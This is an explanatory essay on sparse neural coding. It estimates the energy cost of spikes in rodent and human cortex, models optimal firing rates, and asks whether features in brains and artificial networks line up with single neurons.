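# Sparse coding, the energy cost of neural firing, and why features might line up with single neurons

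## Neurons, codes and the question of a basis

Sparse coding represents information by activating only a few neurons in a large population at a time. Neuroscientists have proposed that the brain's sensory areas work this way. A common argument for this is that the electrical pulses neurons use to signal consume energy, so an animal that has to forage for food should use few of them. Many people extend this argument and expect each neuron in such a code to stand for one recognisable thing, such as a face or an edge at a particular angle. If they are right, we could understand a network, whether of cells or of software, by studying one neuron at a time.

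The pulse, which physiologists call a spike, is a brief jump in the voltage across the cell's membrane that travels down the cell's output fibre to other neurons. Spikes look much alike, so most theories of coding count them and ignore their shape. A neuron's firing rate is the number of spikes it sends per second, and its tuning is how that rate depends on what is happening in the world. *Principles of perceptual representation*, a chapter of the textbook *Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience*, treats a neural representation as the full set of tuning functions, one for each neuron in the population. The chapter leaves out codes that rely on the exact timing of spikes. Such codes exist, but the usual energy argument is about rates.

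A population vector lists the simultaneous firing rates of many neurons in a fixed order. Three neurons that fire at 5, 0 and 12 spikes per second give the vector (5, 0, 12), which is a point in a space with one axis per neuron. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the angle of an edge or the language of a word.

### What a rotation keeps and what it changes

Suppose two neurons have to represent two features of a moving spot, its brightness *a* and its speed *b*, each measured as a departure from the average. In the simplest code the first neuron's rate departs from its baseline by *a* and the second neuron's by *b*. Now turn the whole code by 45 degrees, so that the departures become

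neuron 1: (*a* − *b*)/√2  neuron 2: (*a* + *b*)/√2

For a spot with *a* = 4 and *b* = 2, the original code gives (4, 2) and the rotated one gives (1.41, 4.24). Both points lie 4.47 from the origin. A rotation is any change of axes that, like this one, preserves the lengths of all population vectors and the angles between them.

A downstream neuron can recover the brightness from either code. Suppose it is a linear reader, which multiplies each incoming rate by a fixed weight and adds up the results. In the original code it uses the weights (1, 0) and gets 4. In the rotated code it uses (0.71, 0.71) and gets 0.71 × 1.41 + 0.71 × 4.24, which is again 4. The same is true of every quantity a linear reader could extract, because (*R***w**)·(*R***r**) = **w**·**r**, where **r** is the population vector, **w** the reader's weights and *R* the rotation. The new weights are no larger overall than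 the old ones, so noise of equal size on every neuron does no more harm than before.

The individual neurons, though, are tuned differently. The first neuron's rate, which did not depend on speed before the rotation, now rises with brightness and falls with speed, so a physiologist recording from it would describe a different kind of cell.

Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, call this a symmetry because rotation changes how individual neurons behave but not what the population computes. On this view, the neurons are one arbitrary choice of axes among infinitely many, and it is unclear why any single neuron should mean anything.

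Yet single neurons have taught physiologists a good deal. Whittington and Dorrell give the example of place cells and grid cells, which help a rodent find its way. Place cells fire at one spot in a room, and grid cells fire at many spots laid out in a regular lattice. When researchers compress the activity of either population to a few dimensions, the results look very similar, though place cells seem to support memory and grid cells reusable spatial knowledge. Whittington and Dorrell admit that this is slightly a straw man, because other analyses of whole populations would tell the two apart. They argue that biology breaks the symmetry between the neuron axes and rotated ones, because firing rates cannot fall below zero and most kinds of energy cost (all except a cost on the sum of squares) treat the two sets of axes differently.

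Researchers on artificial networks call axes that stand out in this way a privileged basis. These axes, usually the single neurons, differ from all rotated sets because of something in the network or its costs. The term comes from work at the AI company Anthropic on transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, beginning in 2021 with *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running list of numbers, the residual stream, and later layers read from that list through linear maps, so in theory the stream's individual coordinates have no special significance. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, report that trained models do not match this prediction, and tentatively attribute the mismatch to a detail of the training procedure that treats each coordinate separately.

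The case is clearer inside a layer. Many networks apply a function called ReLU to every neuron, which keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. ReLU turns the vector (3, −3) into (3, 0), and the 45-degree rotation then gives (2.12, 2.12). If the rotation comes first, the vector becomes (4.24, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged. Because the order matters, adjusting the weights on either side of such a layer cannot undo the effect of rotating it. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (Bird, 2025) argues more generally that a function applied to each element separately breaks the rotational symmetry of the space, and that the network may rearrange its activity in response.

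A privileged basis makes the neuron axes special, but it does not determine whether features line up with them. In an aligned code, each neuron varies with at most one feature, as in the brightness-and-speed code before the rotation. Neurons in the rotated code have mixed selectivity, which means that each responds to several variables or to their combinations. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) begins with an ideal image classifier in which one neuron responds only to red and another only to curves that face left. Real networks sometimes come close to this ideal, but often do not. *Toy Models of Superposition* attributes the difference to two opposing forces. A privileged basis promotes alignment between features and neurons, while superposition, the storage of more features than there are neurons, works against it.

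### Local, sparse and dense codes

How many neurons are active at once is a separate question. Suppose there are ten neurons, each either on or off. If exactly one is on for any input, the code is local and has ten possible patterns. If exactly two are on, the code is still sparse and has 45. If five are on, it is dense and has 252.

| Neurons active | Kind of code | Patterns available | Patterns that include any given neuron |
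|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | local | 10 | 1 |
| 2 of 10 | sparse | 45 | 9 |
| 5 of 10 | dense | 252 | 126 |

The last column shows that a single neuron's spike reveals less about the input when the vocabulary is larger. A spike is enough to identify the input in the local code, but it rules out only half of the possibilities in the dense code.

"Sparse" covers a wide range between the ends of this scale, with no sharp borders. One measurement gives an idea of where a real animal might sit. *How many neurons are sufficient for perception of cortical activity?* puts the threshold for noticing activity at about 14 neurons in barrel cortex, the part of a rodent's brain that handles touch from the whiskers. The upper layers of a single barrel, the patch for one whisker, hold about 2,000 neurons, so the threshold is clearly more than one neuron but less than one per cent of that number. The cortex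 may ordinarily use many more cells than this minimum to register a touch.

Sparseness can also be measured either across neurons or across inputs. Population sparseness means that few neurons are active for any one input, and lifetime sparseness means that each neuron is active for few inputs. A code can have one without the other. If the same two neurons out of ten fired for every input, the code would have population sparseness, but those two neurons would lack lifetime sparseness.

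The word "sparse" has other meanings outside this field. Machine-learning papers often call features sparse when each one is rare in the data, as mentions of Lisbon are rare in sentences. Engineers also call a network sparse when most of its connections have a strength of zero. Neither property determines how many neurons fire. A network could mark the rare sentence about Lisbon by switching on half of its neurons, and a neuron with only three inputs can fire constantly. Rare features or missing connections are therefore not evidence for a sparse code without further argument.

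### Barlow's economy of impulses

The idea that the brain should save spikes is older than the energy argument. In *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages* (1961), Horace Barlow, a physiologist at Cambridge, favoured the hypothesis that the relay stations between the sense organs and the cortex reduce redundancy, the fraction of a channel's capacity that its messages leave unused. On his assumptions a relay can do this only by lowering the average number of spikes, so it gives the most common inputs the outputs with the fewest spikes and keeps outputs with many spikes for rare events. He called this "economy of impulses", a phrase he reused in the title of a 1969 chapter. He also speculated that at the highest level a very few neurons, perhaps only one, might stand for everything an animal senses at a given instant. If a million cells together produced one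 spike every tenth of a second, each cell would fire about once a day. By 1972, in a paper that proposed a "neuron doctrine" for the psychology of perception, he had settled on a less extreme view, with a fairly small number of active "cardinal cells", each more selective than a neuron in a typical distributed code.

The 1961 argument is about channel capacity, not energy. Barlow (2001) withdrew much of it in *Redundancy reduction revisited*. The two human optic nerves contain about two million fibres, and the first visual area of the cortex alone has around a billion neurons, so the brain does not seem to be compressing its messages to fit a smaller channel. He still argued that few neurons should be active at once, but for a different reason. An animal that learns must estimate how often things happen, and in a dense code every neuron that fires for the input of interest also fires for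 many others, which makes the count unreliable. In the simplest model that he and a colleague studied, counting *R* different inputs reliably takes roughly *R* neurons, whereas a dense code could label them with log₂ *R*. For 1,024 inputs, that is about a thousand neurons for reliable counting and ten for labelling.

He noted that the energy argument, which he credited to Levy and Baxter's 1996 work, is independent of this one and that both advantages could be real. *Neural correlates of sparse coding and dimensionality reduction* makes the same distinction: "efficiency" in "efficient coding" is a term from information theory and does not mean low energy use. So finding sparse firing in a real brain would not by itself show that energy was the cause.

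Barlow's 1961 paper also contains a small example that challenges the expectation that a code with few spikes will be an aligned one. Two fibres, A and B, enter a relay and two fibres, X and Y, leave it. Both inputs fire infrequently, and B hardly ever fires without A. Suppose, for illustration, that in a given time slot neither fires with probability 0.90, both fire with probability 0.06, A fires alone with probability 0.039 and B fires alone with probability 0.001. Passing the inputs straight through takes an average of 0.160 spikes per slot. The lossless code with the fewest spikes on average uses silence for the most common case and a spike in both outputs for the rarest, B alone. It can then use X for A alone and Y for A and B together. This reduces the average to 0.101 spikes per slot, a saving of more than a third.

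But neuron X now fires when only one of A and B is active, so its response can't be described in terms of either input alone. X has mixed selectivity relative to A and B, though it is perfectly aligned if the list of features includes "the inputs differ". A code is always aligned to some particular list of features, and economy alone does not guarantee that this list will be the one an observer had in mind.

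### The argument as a chain

The path from the energy bill to the meaning of single neurons consists of five claims:

1. Spikes are costly.
2. Costly spikes favour low firing rates.
3. Low firing rates mean sparse codes.
4. Sparse codes align features with single neurons.
5. Artificial networks do the same.

People tend to take the early steps of this argument quickly. *Exploiting neuro-inspired dynamic sparsity for energy-efficient intelligent perception*, a 2025 review, gets from the energy an animal can forage to sparsely firing neurons in three sentences. Physiologists can measure, or at least estimate, the energy a spike uses. Explaining low firing rates takes more than that, because a silent brain would use the least energy. How far rates should fall depends on how much information each spike adds.

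The third claim is not true by definition. Ten neurons that each fire once per second produce as many spikes as one neuron that fires ten times per second beside nine silent ones, but only the second arrangement is sparse in the sense of having few active neurons. If the energy the brain uses for firing depends only on the total number of spikes, both arrangements use the same amount, so something else must determine which one the brain uses.

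Any conclusion about single neurons depends on the fourth claim, which is also the easiest to assume without noticing. In the earlier code with two active neurons out of ten, we could assign the 45 patterns at random to 45 different inputs. Every input would still activate just two neurons, so the code would be as sparse as before, but each neuron would respond to nine inputs that need not have anything in common. Whittington and Dorrell argue that nonnegative firing rates and an energy cost can together lead each neuron to represent one variable, but they say this also depends on how the variables are distributed in the task.

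Artificial networks use no metabolic energy, so the fifth claim needs some other constraint in its place. Whittington and Dorrell point to regularisation, a penalty on large activities or connection strengths that engineers can add during training. People easily mistake the fifth claim for a weaker one, that features correspond to directions in the space of activations. *Thoughts on Toy Models of Superposition*, an online commentary, separates this weaker claim from the stronger claim that features correspond to individual neurons. The rotated code for brightness and speed satisfies only the weaker claim, since each feature has its own direction but neither neuron stands for either feature.

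## What a spike costs in energy

The inside of a resting neuron is about 70 millivolts more negative than the outside. Sodium ions are plentiful outside the cell and potassium ions inside it, and both leak slowly through the membrane. A protein called the sodium-potassium pump puts them back. Each cycle of the pump moves three sodium ions out and two potassium ions in, using one molecule of ATP (adenosine triphosphate), which fuels most of a cell's work.

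During a spike, channels in the membrane open, sodium rushes in and the voltage rises by about 100 millivolts. Potassium then flows out and brings the voltage back down. This uses almost no ATP at the time, because the ions are flowing down gradients that the sodium-potassium pump built earlier. The pump uses ATP afterwards to remove the extra sodium, at roughly one ATP for every three sodium ions.

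As the spike travels down the axon, the cell's output fibre, sodium enters all along the way. The axon meets other neurons at thousands of synapses, and at some of these the spike releases a vesicle, a small packet of a transmitter chemical, usually glutamate. The glutamate opens channels in the receiving cell, letting in more sodium, which that cell's pumps have to remove. About 100 ions enter for each glutamate molecule, so pumping them out takes far more energy than recycling the glutamate. Much of the energy used as a result of one neuron's spike is therefore used by other neurons.

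### A budget for the rodent brain

Attwell and Laughlin (2001), in *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain*, added up these steps from published measurements of rodent cells. They started with the geometry of the axon. A membrane stores charge like a capacitor, so the charge needed to change its voltage depends on its area. Their typical axon is 4 cm long and 0.3 micrometres wide, and each square centimetre of membrane has a capacitance of one microfarad:

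charge = π × (0.3 × 10⁻⁴ cm) × (4 cm) × (10⁻⁶ F/cm²) × (0.1 V) ≈ 3.8 × 10⁻¹¹ coulombs

For one spike, at least 2.4 × 10⁸ sodium ions or so must enter the axon. Including the cell body and the dendrites, the branches that receive input, raises the minimum to 2.9 × 10⁸. Attwell and Laughlin multiplied this by four, a factor taken from work on squid, because sodium and potassium currents flow at the same time and partly cancel. Pumping out three sodium ions takes one ATP, so the spike itself uses 3.84 × 10⁸ ATP.

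The estimate for the synapses is based on an axon with 8,000 release sites and assumes that each spike releases a vesicle at a quarter of them. Each of the 2,000 vesicles accounts for about 164,000 ATP, including 140,000 for its effects in the receiving cell. This adds 3.28 × 10⁸ ATP, bringing the total for one spike to about 7.1 × 10⁸.

Staying at rest costs energy too. A neuron uses 3.42 × 10⁸ ATP per second to maintain its resting voltage, and the glial cell (a type of support cell) that goes with it uses another 1.02 × 10⁸. Attwell and Laughlin assumed an average of 4 spikes per second, the top of the range of averages reported for rats moving about freely. Their total is then

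4 × (7.12 × 10⁸) + 4.44 × 10⁸ ≈ 3.29 × 10⁹ ATP per neuron per second

Spikes account for 47% of this, currents in receiving cells for 34%, resting voltages for 13% and the recycling of glutamate for 3%.

Attwell and Laughlin checked their total against the glucose that rat cortex consumes. Their budget for signalling comes to 30 micromoles of ATP per gram of tissue per minute. Other work, such as making proteins, adds an estimated 10, for a total of 40, which is within the measured range of 33 to 50. The match is encouraging, but errors in the estimate could have cancelled out. Published values for the strength of cortical synapses differed by more than a factor of ten, so they relied partly on measurements of synapses elsewhere in the brain. They also worried that recordings miss neurons that seldom fire, which would make their figure of 4 spikes per second too high.

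On these figures, one extra spike per second in every neuron raises the energy use of grey matter by about 16%. At an average of 18 spikes per second, the cortex would use energy at the highest rate that human muscle can sustain.

### Lennie's limit for the human cortex

In *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, Lennie (2003) scaled this budget up to human neurons, which have longer axons and more synapses. He used an average of 17,500 synapses per neuron and assumed that half of them release nothing when a spike arrives. By his estimate, each spike uses 1.2 × 10⁹ ATP for the currents in receiving cells, 0.92 × 10⁹ for conducting the spike, and 0.21 × 10⁹ for release and recycling. He put the total at 2.4 × 10⁹, or 3.3 times the figure for a rat.

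Attwell and Laughlin had assumed a firing rate and worked out the energy. Lennie went the other way, from the energy the cortex uses to the rate it can support:

| Step | ATP molecules per minute, whole cortex |
|---|---|
| Supply from glucose | 3.4 × 10²¹ |
| Share used by the sodium-potassium pump, about half | 1.7 × 10²¹ |
| Pumping needed for the resting voltages of neurons and glia | 1.3 × 10²¹ |
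| Remainder for spikes | 3.9 × 10²⁰ |

The pump does most of the work that follows a spike, and accounts for 2.2 × 10⁹ of its 2.4 × 10⁹ ATP. With 1.9 × 10¹⁰ neurons in the cortex, the average rate is

3.9 × 10²⁰ ÷ (60 × 1.9 × 10¹⁰ × 2.2 × 10⁹) ≈ 0.16 spikes per second

or about one spike per neuron every six seconds. Neurons in a monkey's cortex can fire at up to 100 spikes per second during a task, at least briefly. Lennie took 10 spikes in 200 milliseconds, a rate of 50 per second, as a strong signal. Since 50 is about 312 times 0.16, only one neuron in 312 can send such a signal at any moment, and only if all the others are silent.

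That last condition matters because the division gives only an average firing rate, and the cortex could also reach that average if every neuron fired once every six seconds. Lennie concludes that the code is sparse because he assumes that a useful signal is a fast burst.

The limit also holds only if the cortex's energy use stays at its present level. A tenfold rise in firing, to 1.6 spikes per second, would slightly more than double that use. At 1.8 spikes per second, the cortex would use more energy than the whole brain normally does, and at 13 spikes per second, more than the whole body does. An animal could conceivably supply the extra energy at the low end of that range, but doing so would be a heavy burden.

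The estimate of 0.16 spikes per second is uncertain because it comes from subtracting one large number from another of similar size, so modest errors in either can change it a lot. Estimates of the pump's share of cortical energy run from 40% to 60%. Lennie reports that the lower figure would cut the rate to 0.02 spikes per second and the higher one would raise it to 0.30. When he set several uncertain values at once to reduce the energy each spike uses and increase the energy available, he got 0.94. The exact figure is therefore unreliable, but it is hard to get an average of more than about one spike per second from his method.

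Energy can also move between regions. Glucose use in human visual cortex rises by about 50% when a person goes from darkness to a rich flickering display. Lennie calculated that this would let between 1 in 63 and 1 in 25 neurons there fire at 50 spikes per second, and thought 1 in 63 more likely. So a busy region can be several times more active than the cortical average, as long as other regions are quieter.

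### The correction from squid to mammals

The factor of four in these budgets goes back to the physiologist Alan Hodgkin's estimate for the squid giant axon. In that axon, potassium starts to leave while sodium is still entering. The two currents partly cancel, so about four times as much sodium enters during a spike as the voltage change alone would need.

Mammalian neurons turned out to waste much less. In 2009, Alle, Roth and Geiger measured spikes in mossy fibres, a type of axon in the hippocampus, and estimated the factor at about 1.3. Alle warned in The Scientist's *Neurons don't waste energy* that they had shown this at one axon and that others needed checking. The article also notes that they predicted the ATP use rather than measuring it directly. Also in 2009, Carter and Bean found a factor of 1.24 in pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex, and 2 in Purkinje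 cells, the large output neurons of the cerebellum.

*Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum* (Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell, 2012) revises the rodent budget by lowering the ratio of sodium entry during a spike to the theoretical minimum from 4 to 1.24. This reduces the estimated energy for the spike itself by 69% and for all signalling by 32%. In the revised budget, currents in receiving cells use 50% of the signalling energy, spikes use 21%, and maintaining resting voltages uses 20%. The estimate for the total energy used per spike, including its effects at synapses, falls from 7.1 × 10⁸ ATP molecules to about 4.5 × 10⁸.

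Zhou and Yu (2018), in *Synaptic E-I Balance Underlies Efficient Neural Coding*, conclude that Lennie's estimate of under 1% of neurons active at once is incorrect because it relies on the energy used by spikes in cold-blooded animals. They are right about the input, but correcting it still leaves the estimate under 1%. If conducting a spike takes 1.24/4 of the energy Lennie assumed, his 0.92 × 10⁹ ATP becomes 0.29 × 10⁹, and the pumping for each spike drops from 2.2 × 10⁹ to about 1.57 × 10⁹. The same division then gives 0.22 spikes per second, or one neuron in about 230 firing at 50 per second. Even if conduction took no energy, the rate would reach only about 0.27, because the receiving cells use more than half of the energy for a human spike. Zhou and Yu still consider spiking energy-intensive.

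Howarth and colleagues note that the measured energy use of the cortex has not changed, so if signalling uses less of that energy, the saving may go to housekeeping (the upkeep any cell needs) rather than to extra spikes.

Other estimates differ by more than the squid correction. *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020) estimates that a spike in a human cortical neuron uses only 3.6 × 10⁸ ATP molecules, less than a sixth of Lennie's figure. Dividing Lennie's energy budget by this number gives an average rate of a little under one spike per second, about the same as his extreme case. At that rate, roughly one neuron in 53 could fire at 50 spikes per second. Under all of these revisions, spikes still use enough energy to keep average rates low, but the share of neurons that can be active together is uncertain by at least a factor of four.

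### Communication and computation

Levy and Calvert (2021), in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, divide the energy by function instead of by physical process, as these budgets do. They define computation as a neuron's combining of its inputs up to the point where it fires, and communication as the sending of the result to other cells through spikes and transmitter release. The ratio in their title implies that a neuron can do a good deal of combining with the energy needed to send one message. They also calculated that a neuron would get the most information per joule with about 2,000 working inputs, which is close to the number they derived from data.

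The factor of 35 is hard to reconcile with the finding of Howarth and colleagues that receiving cells use half of the signalling energy, because the currents in those cells combine the inputs. One energy budget is for humans and the other for rodents, and their categories have different boundaries. The ratio depends on these choices, so it would be risky to treat it as a second measurement of the energy a spike uses.

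The 20 watts often quoted for the brain is the energy in its glucose, much of which turns into heat before it can do any work. *Unsupervised sleep-like intra- and inter-layer plasticity categorizes and improves energy efficiency* (2026), which uses Levy and Calvert's figures to calibrate an energy estimate for simulated neurons, starts from 17.0 watts of glucose. About 6.2 watts of this become available as ATP, and the grey matter of the cortex gets about 3.1.

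### The cost of firing and the cost of staying alive

Only some of this energy depends on how often neurons fire. The rest maintains resting voltages and keeps the cells in repair, and a silent neuron needs it as well. The split differs sharply between the budgets:

| Budget | Average spikes per second | Energy that depends on spikes | Resting voltages | Housekeeping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attwell and Laughlin, rodent | 4 (assumed) | 65% | 10% | 25% |
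| Howarth and colleagues, rodent | 4 (assumed) | 60% | 15% | 25% (assumed) |
| Lennie, human | 0.16 (calculated) | about 13% | 38% | just under half |

How the brain's energy is split between spikes and upkeep that doesn't depend on firing affects how to read brain scans. Quanta Magazine's *How much energy does it take to think* (2025) describes a review by the neuroscientist Sharna Jamadar's laboratory, which used scans of glucose use and blood flow to compare brains at work and at rest. Brains working on a task used only about 5% more energy. A resting brain is also firing, and most of its energy may go on upkeep, so the small increase doesn't show that thinking needs few extra spikes or that each spike uses little energy. If the cortex used 5% more energy and all of the extra went to spikes, firing would rise by almost 40% on Lennie's budget and by about 8% on the rodent ones.

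The energy used to generate spikes seems to be nearly proportional to their number. Howarth and colleagues cite Carter and Bean's finding that the sodium entering per spike hardly changes at rates up to 300 per second. At synapses, however, later spikes in a fast train may use less energy. Attwell and Laughlin report that a cortical synapse releases a vesicle for at least half of the spikes that arrive at low rates, but that this share may more than halve above 5 spikes per second.

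Spiking therefore uses more energy when ten neurons each fire once per second than when one fires ten times per second and the other nine are silent, although the number of spikes is the same. With the revised energy estimate for a rodent spike, and release at half of the synapses in the slow-firing neurons and a quarter in the fast-firing one, the spikes use about 7.8 × 10⁹ ATP per second in the first case and 4.5 × 10⁹ in the second. Saving energy may therefore mildly favor concentrating spikes in few neurons, though releasing fewer vesicles also weakens each spike's effect on the receiving cells. The calculation doesn't depend on what the spikes represent, so a spike from a neuron tuned to one feature uses as much energy as a spike from one that mixes several.

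In both arrangements, keeping the ten neurons and their glial cells at rest uses another 4.4 × 10⁹ ATP molecules per second. A neuron uses its share of this energy even when it is silent, and a code that gives every object its own mostly silent neuron would need a great many neurons. Partly for this reason, Attwell and Laughlin's energy budget implies that it is more efficient to use codes in which several neurons are active together, up to about 15% of the population.

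## How an energy cost lowers the best firing rate

A neuron that never fires uses no energy on spikes but conveys nothing to other cells, so the best firing rate must be above zero. Levy and Baxter (1996), in *Energy Efficient Neural Codes*, judged a code by the information it transmits per unit of energy. They started from Barlow's "economy of impulses" and added the energy a neuron needs to recover from a spike, relative to what it uses when inactive. When this energy is included, the codes that can represent the most are generally no longer the best.

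### The best rate for an on-off neuron

The simplest version of the calculation divides time into short slots. In each slot the neuron either fires one spike, with probability *p*, or stays silent. A silent slot uses 1 unit of energy and a slot with a spike uses *r* units, so the average energy use per slot is 1 + (*r* − 1)*p*.

If there is no noise, the information in a slot equals its entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the slot is:

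*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

Entropy peaks at one bit when *p* = 0.5 and falls to zero when the neuron always fires or never does. The quantity to maximise is *H*(*p*)/(1 + (*r* − 1)*p*), the number of bits per unit of energy. Setting its derivative to zero gives

log₂((1 − *p*)/*p*) × (1 + (*r* − 1)*p*) = (*r* − 1) *H*(*p*)

After writing out *H*(*p*), the terms containing *p* log₂ *p* cancel and the rest simplifies to log₂ *p* = *r* log₂(1 − *p*), or

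*p* = (1 − *p*)^*r*

The left side is the probability of one spike, and the right side is the probability of *r* silent slots in a row. Both use *r* units of energy, so two messages that use the same energy are equally likely at the best rate.

| Cost of a spike slot, *r* | Best *p* | Bits per slot at best *p* | Bits per unit of energy at best *p* | Bits per unit of energy at *p* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
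| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.165 | 0.65 | 0.260 | 0.182 |
| 100 | 0.033 | 0.21 | 0.049 | 0.020 |

When a spike uses 100 times as much energy as silence, the neuron should fire in about one slot out of 30. It then transmits only a fifth as much per slot as a neuron that fires half the time, but about 2.5 times as much per unit of energy. The best rate falls more slowly than the energy per spike rises. Raising *r* from 10 to 100 cuts *p* only by a factor of five.

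Real neurons can have more than two levels of output. The abstract of *Energy Efficient Neural Codes* extends the result to analogue neurons, whose activity can take many values. For them too, the best average firing rate falls as activity uses more energy.

*Metabolically Efficient Information Processing* (Balasubramanian, Kimber and Berry, 2001) derives the best code for any set of symbols with different energy costs. Without noise, the probability of a symbol in this code falls exponentially with its cost *E*, in proportion to e^(−*βE*). Information per unit of energy is highest when *β* makes these exponentials add up to 1. For two symbols with costs 1 and *r*, this again gives *p* = (1 − *p*)^*r*.

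The same rule applies to a neuron that can send any number of spikes in a slot. If a slot with *N* spikes costs 1 + *bN*, the probability of *N* spikes in the best code falls by the same factor with each additional spike. When *b* is 9, a slot with one spike costs 10 units. The best code then averages 0.21 spikes per slot, and about 18% of the slots with any spikes have more than one. When *b* is 99, the average is 0.035 and the share is about 3%. A high cost per spike therefore makes the neuron behave much like one that can send only one spike or none.

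### The price of silence

The best firing rate depends only on the ratio of the energy used by a spike to the energy used by a silent slot, so it matters what the silent figure includes. On Attwell and Laughlin's figures for rodents, with slots of 2.5 milliseconds, a spike uses about 640 times as much energy as keeping a neuron and its glial cell at rest for one slot. The formula then gives a best rate of about 3 spikes per second. If the silent figure also includes housekeeping energy, the ratio falls to about 185 and the best rate rises to about 8. Attwell and Laughlin assumed an average rate of 4, so the model's results are plausible, but including housekeeping energy nearly triples the best rate.

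Lennie's figures for the human cortex, leaving out housekeeping energy, give a best rate of about 2.4 spikes per second, 15 times the average rate he thought the cortex's energy supply could support. If both numbers are roughly right, the cortex would get more information from its energy with fewer neurons that each fired more often. It may have so many neurons for another reason, such as the reliable counting in Barlow's argument, or the noiseless model may be too crude for this comparison.

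Schreiber, Machens and colleagues (2002), in *Energy-Efficient Coding with Discrete Stochastic Events*, found a similar effect of fixed costs one level down, in the channels of a membrane. In their model an input sets the probability that each of *N* sodium channels is open, and the number of open channels is the signal. Having more channels averages out the randomness of individual ones, but the cell then has to pump out more sodium. If the input has mean *m* and variance *s*², the information is roughly

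*I* = ½ log₂(1 + *Ns*²/(*m*(1 − *m*)))

and the energy is *b* + *mN*, where *b* is now the fixed cost, measured in open channels. For *m* = 0.5 and *s* = 0.16, these formulas give a best number of about 360 channels when *b* is 500 and about 2,240 when *b* is 5,000. With no fixed cost, a single channel is the most efficient. Schreiber and colleagues note that Levy and Baxter had found the same pattern for spikes, and suspect that it is general: when a signalling system is expensive to build and maintain, it pays to send more through it.

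That reasoning assumes that the animal can choose its pace. Balasubramanian and colleagues distinguish an "exploratory" regime, in which an animal needs a certain amount of information but is in no hurry, from an "immediate" one, in which the task sets the speed, as when a cheetah chases a gazelle. During the chase, the best code uses the least energy to deliver the required information per second. Adding the same fixed energy cost to every symbol doesn't change which code is best, because the animal uses that energy whichever code it has. So fixed energy costs favour more firing only in the exploratory regime.

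### What noise changes

Noise often makes extra signalling worthwhile. In the channel model, the randomness of the channels is the reason to have more than one. But if the input is already noisy, extra channels mostly reproduce that noise, and Schreiber and colleagues found that the best number of channels falls. They cite a possible example in the blowfly's eye, where signals about colour are noisier than signals about brightness. A class of interneurons in the colour pathway uses fewer synapses than comparable cells that handle brightness.

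Noise can also make a low-energy symbol less worth using. Balasubramanian and colleagues calculated the best code for six symbols that use from 1 to 6 units of energy. Without noise, the 1-unit symbol makes up about half of the message, and each extra unit halves a symbol's share. They then added noise that replaced a symbol with a neighbour half of the time. The 1-unit symbol became less common than the 2-unit symbol, because its unreliability outweighed the energy it saved. As they gradually increased the noise, the best probability of some symbols dropped suddenly to almost zero. By the same logic, a neuron whose single spikes often go missing might do better with bursts, even though each burst uses more energy.

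The best firing rate also depends on how noise varies with the rate. In *Efficient Neural Codes under Metabolic Constraints*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2016) studied a neuron whose rate rises steadily with one stimulus, up to a maximum. They looked for the response curve that conveys the most information within an average energy budget. If energy is plentiful and the noise is equally large at every rate, the neuron should use all its rates equally often. When energy is short, it should use low rates more often.

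The bias towards low rates is stronger under Poisson noise, a common model of spike counts in which the variance equals the mean, because high rates are then noisier as well as using more energy. When the energy budget is very small, most responses are close to zero and a few are large. Wang and colleagues offer this as an explanation of sparse coding. They derived it for one neuron across many inputs, so it applies to lifetime sparseness.

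All these models predict a low average rate if spikes use enough energy, but they need a measured cost ratio and noise level to predict a particular number. Balasubramanian and colleagues proposed a test on the output cells of the retina, which often fire in short, well-separated bursts that could serve as symbols. An experimenter would measure the noise, predict the best distribution of burst sizes and compare it with the real one. Balasubramanian and colleagues were unsure how much energy each spike uses, so they suggested adjusting that value until the prediction fitted best. A good fit would then be weaker evidence than if the energy had been measured independently, because the value would have been chosen to match the same data.

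### What happened in hungry mice

A more direct approach is to reduce an animal's energy supply and record from its neurons. In *Neocortex saves energy by reducing coding precision during food scarcity*, Padamsey, Katsanevaki and colleagues (2022) restricted the food of adult male mice for two to three weeks, bringing them down to 85% of their body weight. Before recording, they let the mice eat until full, to separate the effects of long-term scarcity from those of momentary hunger. They recorded from neurons in the upper layers of the visual cortex while the awake mice watched films of natural scenes.

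The neurons fired at the same average rate as those of well-fed mice, and their spikes used the same amount of energy. But their excitatory currents were 29% smaller, and the researchers calculated that pumping the ions back therefore took 29% less ATP. Imaging with a fluorescent ATP sensor confirmed that the cortex was using ATP more slowly. The 29% reduction applies only to excitatory currents, not to the cortex's total energy use, but those currents are the largest item in the revised rodent energy budget.

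Smaller input currents would normally cause fewer spikes, but two changes in the cells compensated. Their electrical resistance rose by 22%, so a given current changed the voltage more, and their resting voltage moved 6 to 7 millivolts closer to the threshold for a spike. But random fluctuations more easily trigger spikes in a neuron that is closer to its threshold. Weak inputs triggered more spikes than in well-fed mice and strong inputs triggered fewer, so the total stayed about the same.

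The spikes became less informative as a result. Many neurons in this area respond best to edges at one angle, and the range of angles that made them fire was 32% broader in the food-restricted mice. A decoder given recordings of many neurons at once could still tell an outdoor scene from a home cage, but it confused similar scenes more often. The mice's behaviour fitted this in a test where they had to swim towards a hidden platform in a pool, marked by a striped pattern at a certain angle. The food-restricted mice did as well as the controls when the angle of the wrong pattern differed by 10 degrees, and worse when it differed by 7.5. At 5 degrees the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

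Low levels of leptin, a hormone from fat cells, seem to trigger the change. When food-restricted mice received leptin for ten days, their tuning and decoding returned to normal. This suggests that the loss of precision is a regulated response to low fat reserves, not simply a result of cells running out of fuel.

The effect may be much weaker in females. Padamsey, Katsanevaki and colleagues (2024), in *Sex-specific resilience of neocortex to food restriction*, blocked ATP production in the visual cortex and timed how long the ATP signal took to fall by half. Food restriction lengthened this time from 8.5 to 10.5 minutes in males. In females, the increase from 8.7 to 9.7 minutes was not statistically significant, and neither was the loss of selectivity for angle. The study could have missed a smaller effect in females. It also reused the earlier recordings from males, so it doesn't independently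 replicate the original finding.

### A model that holds the firing rate fixed

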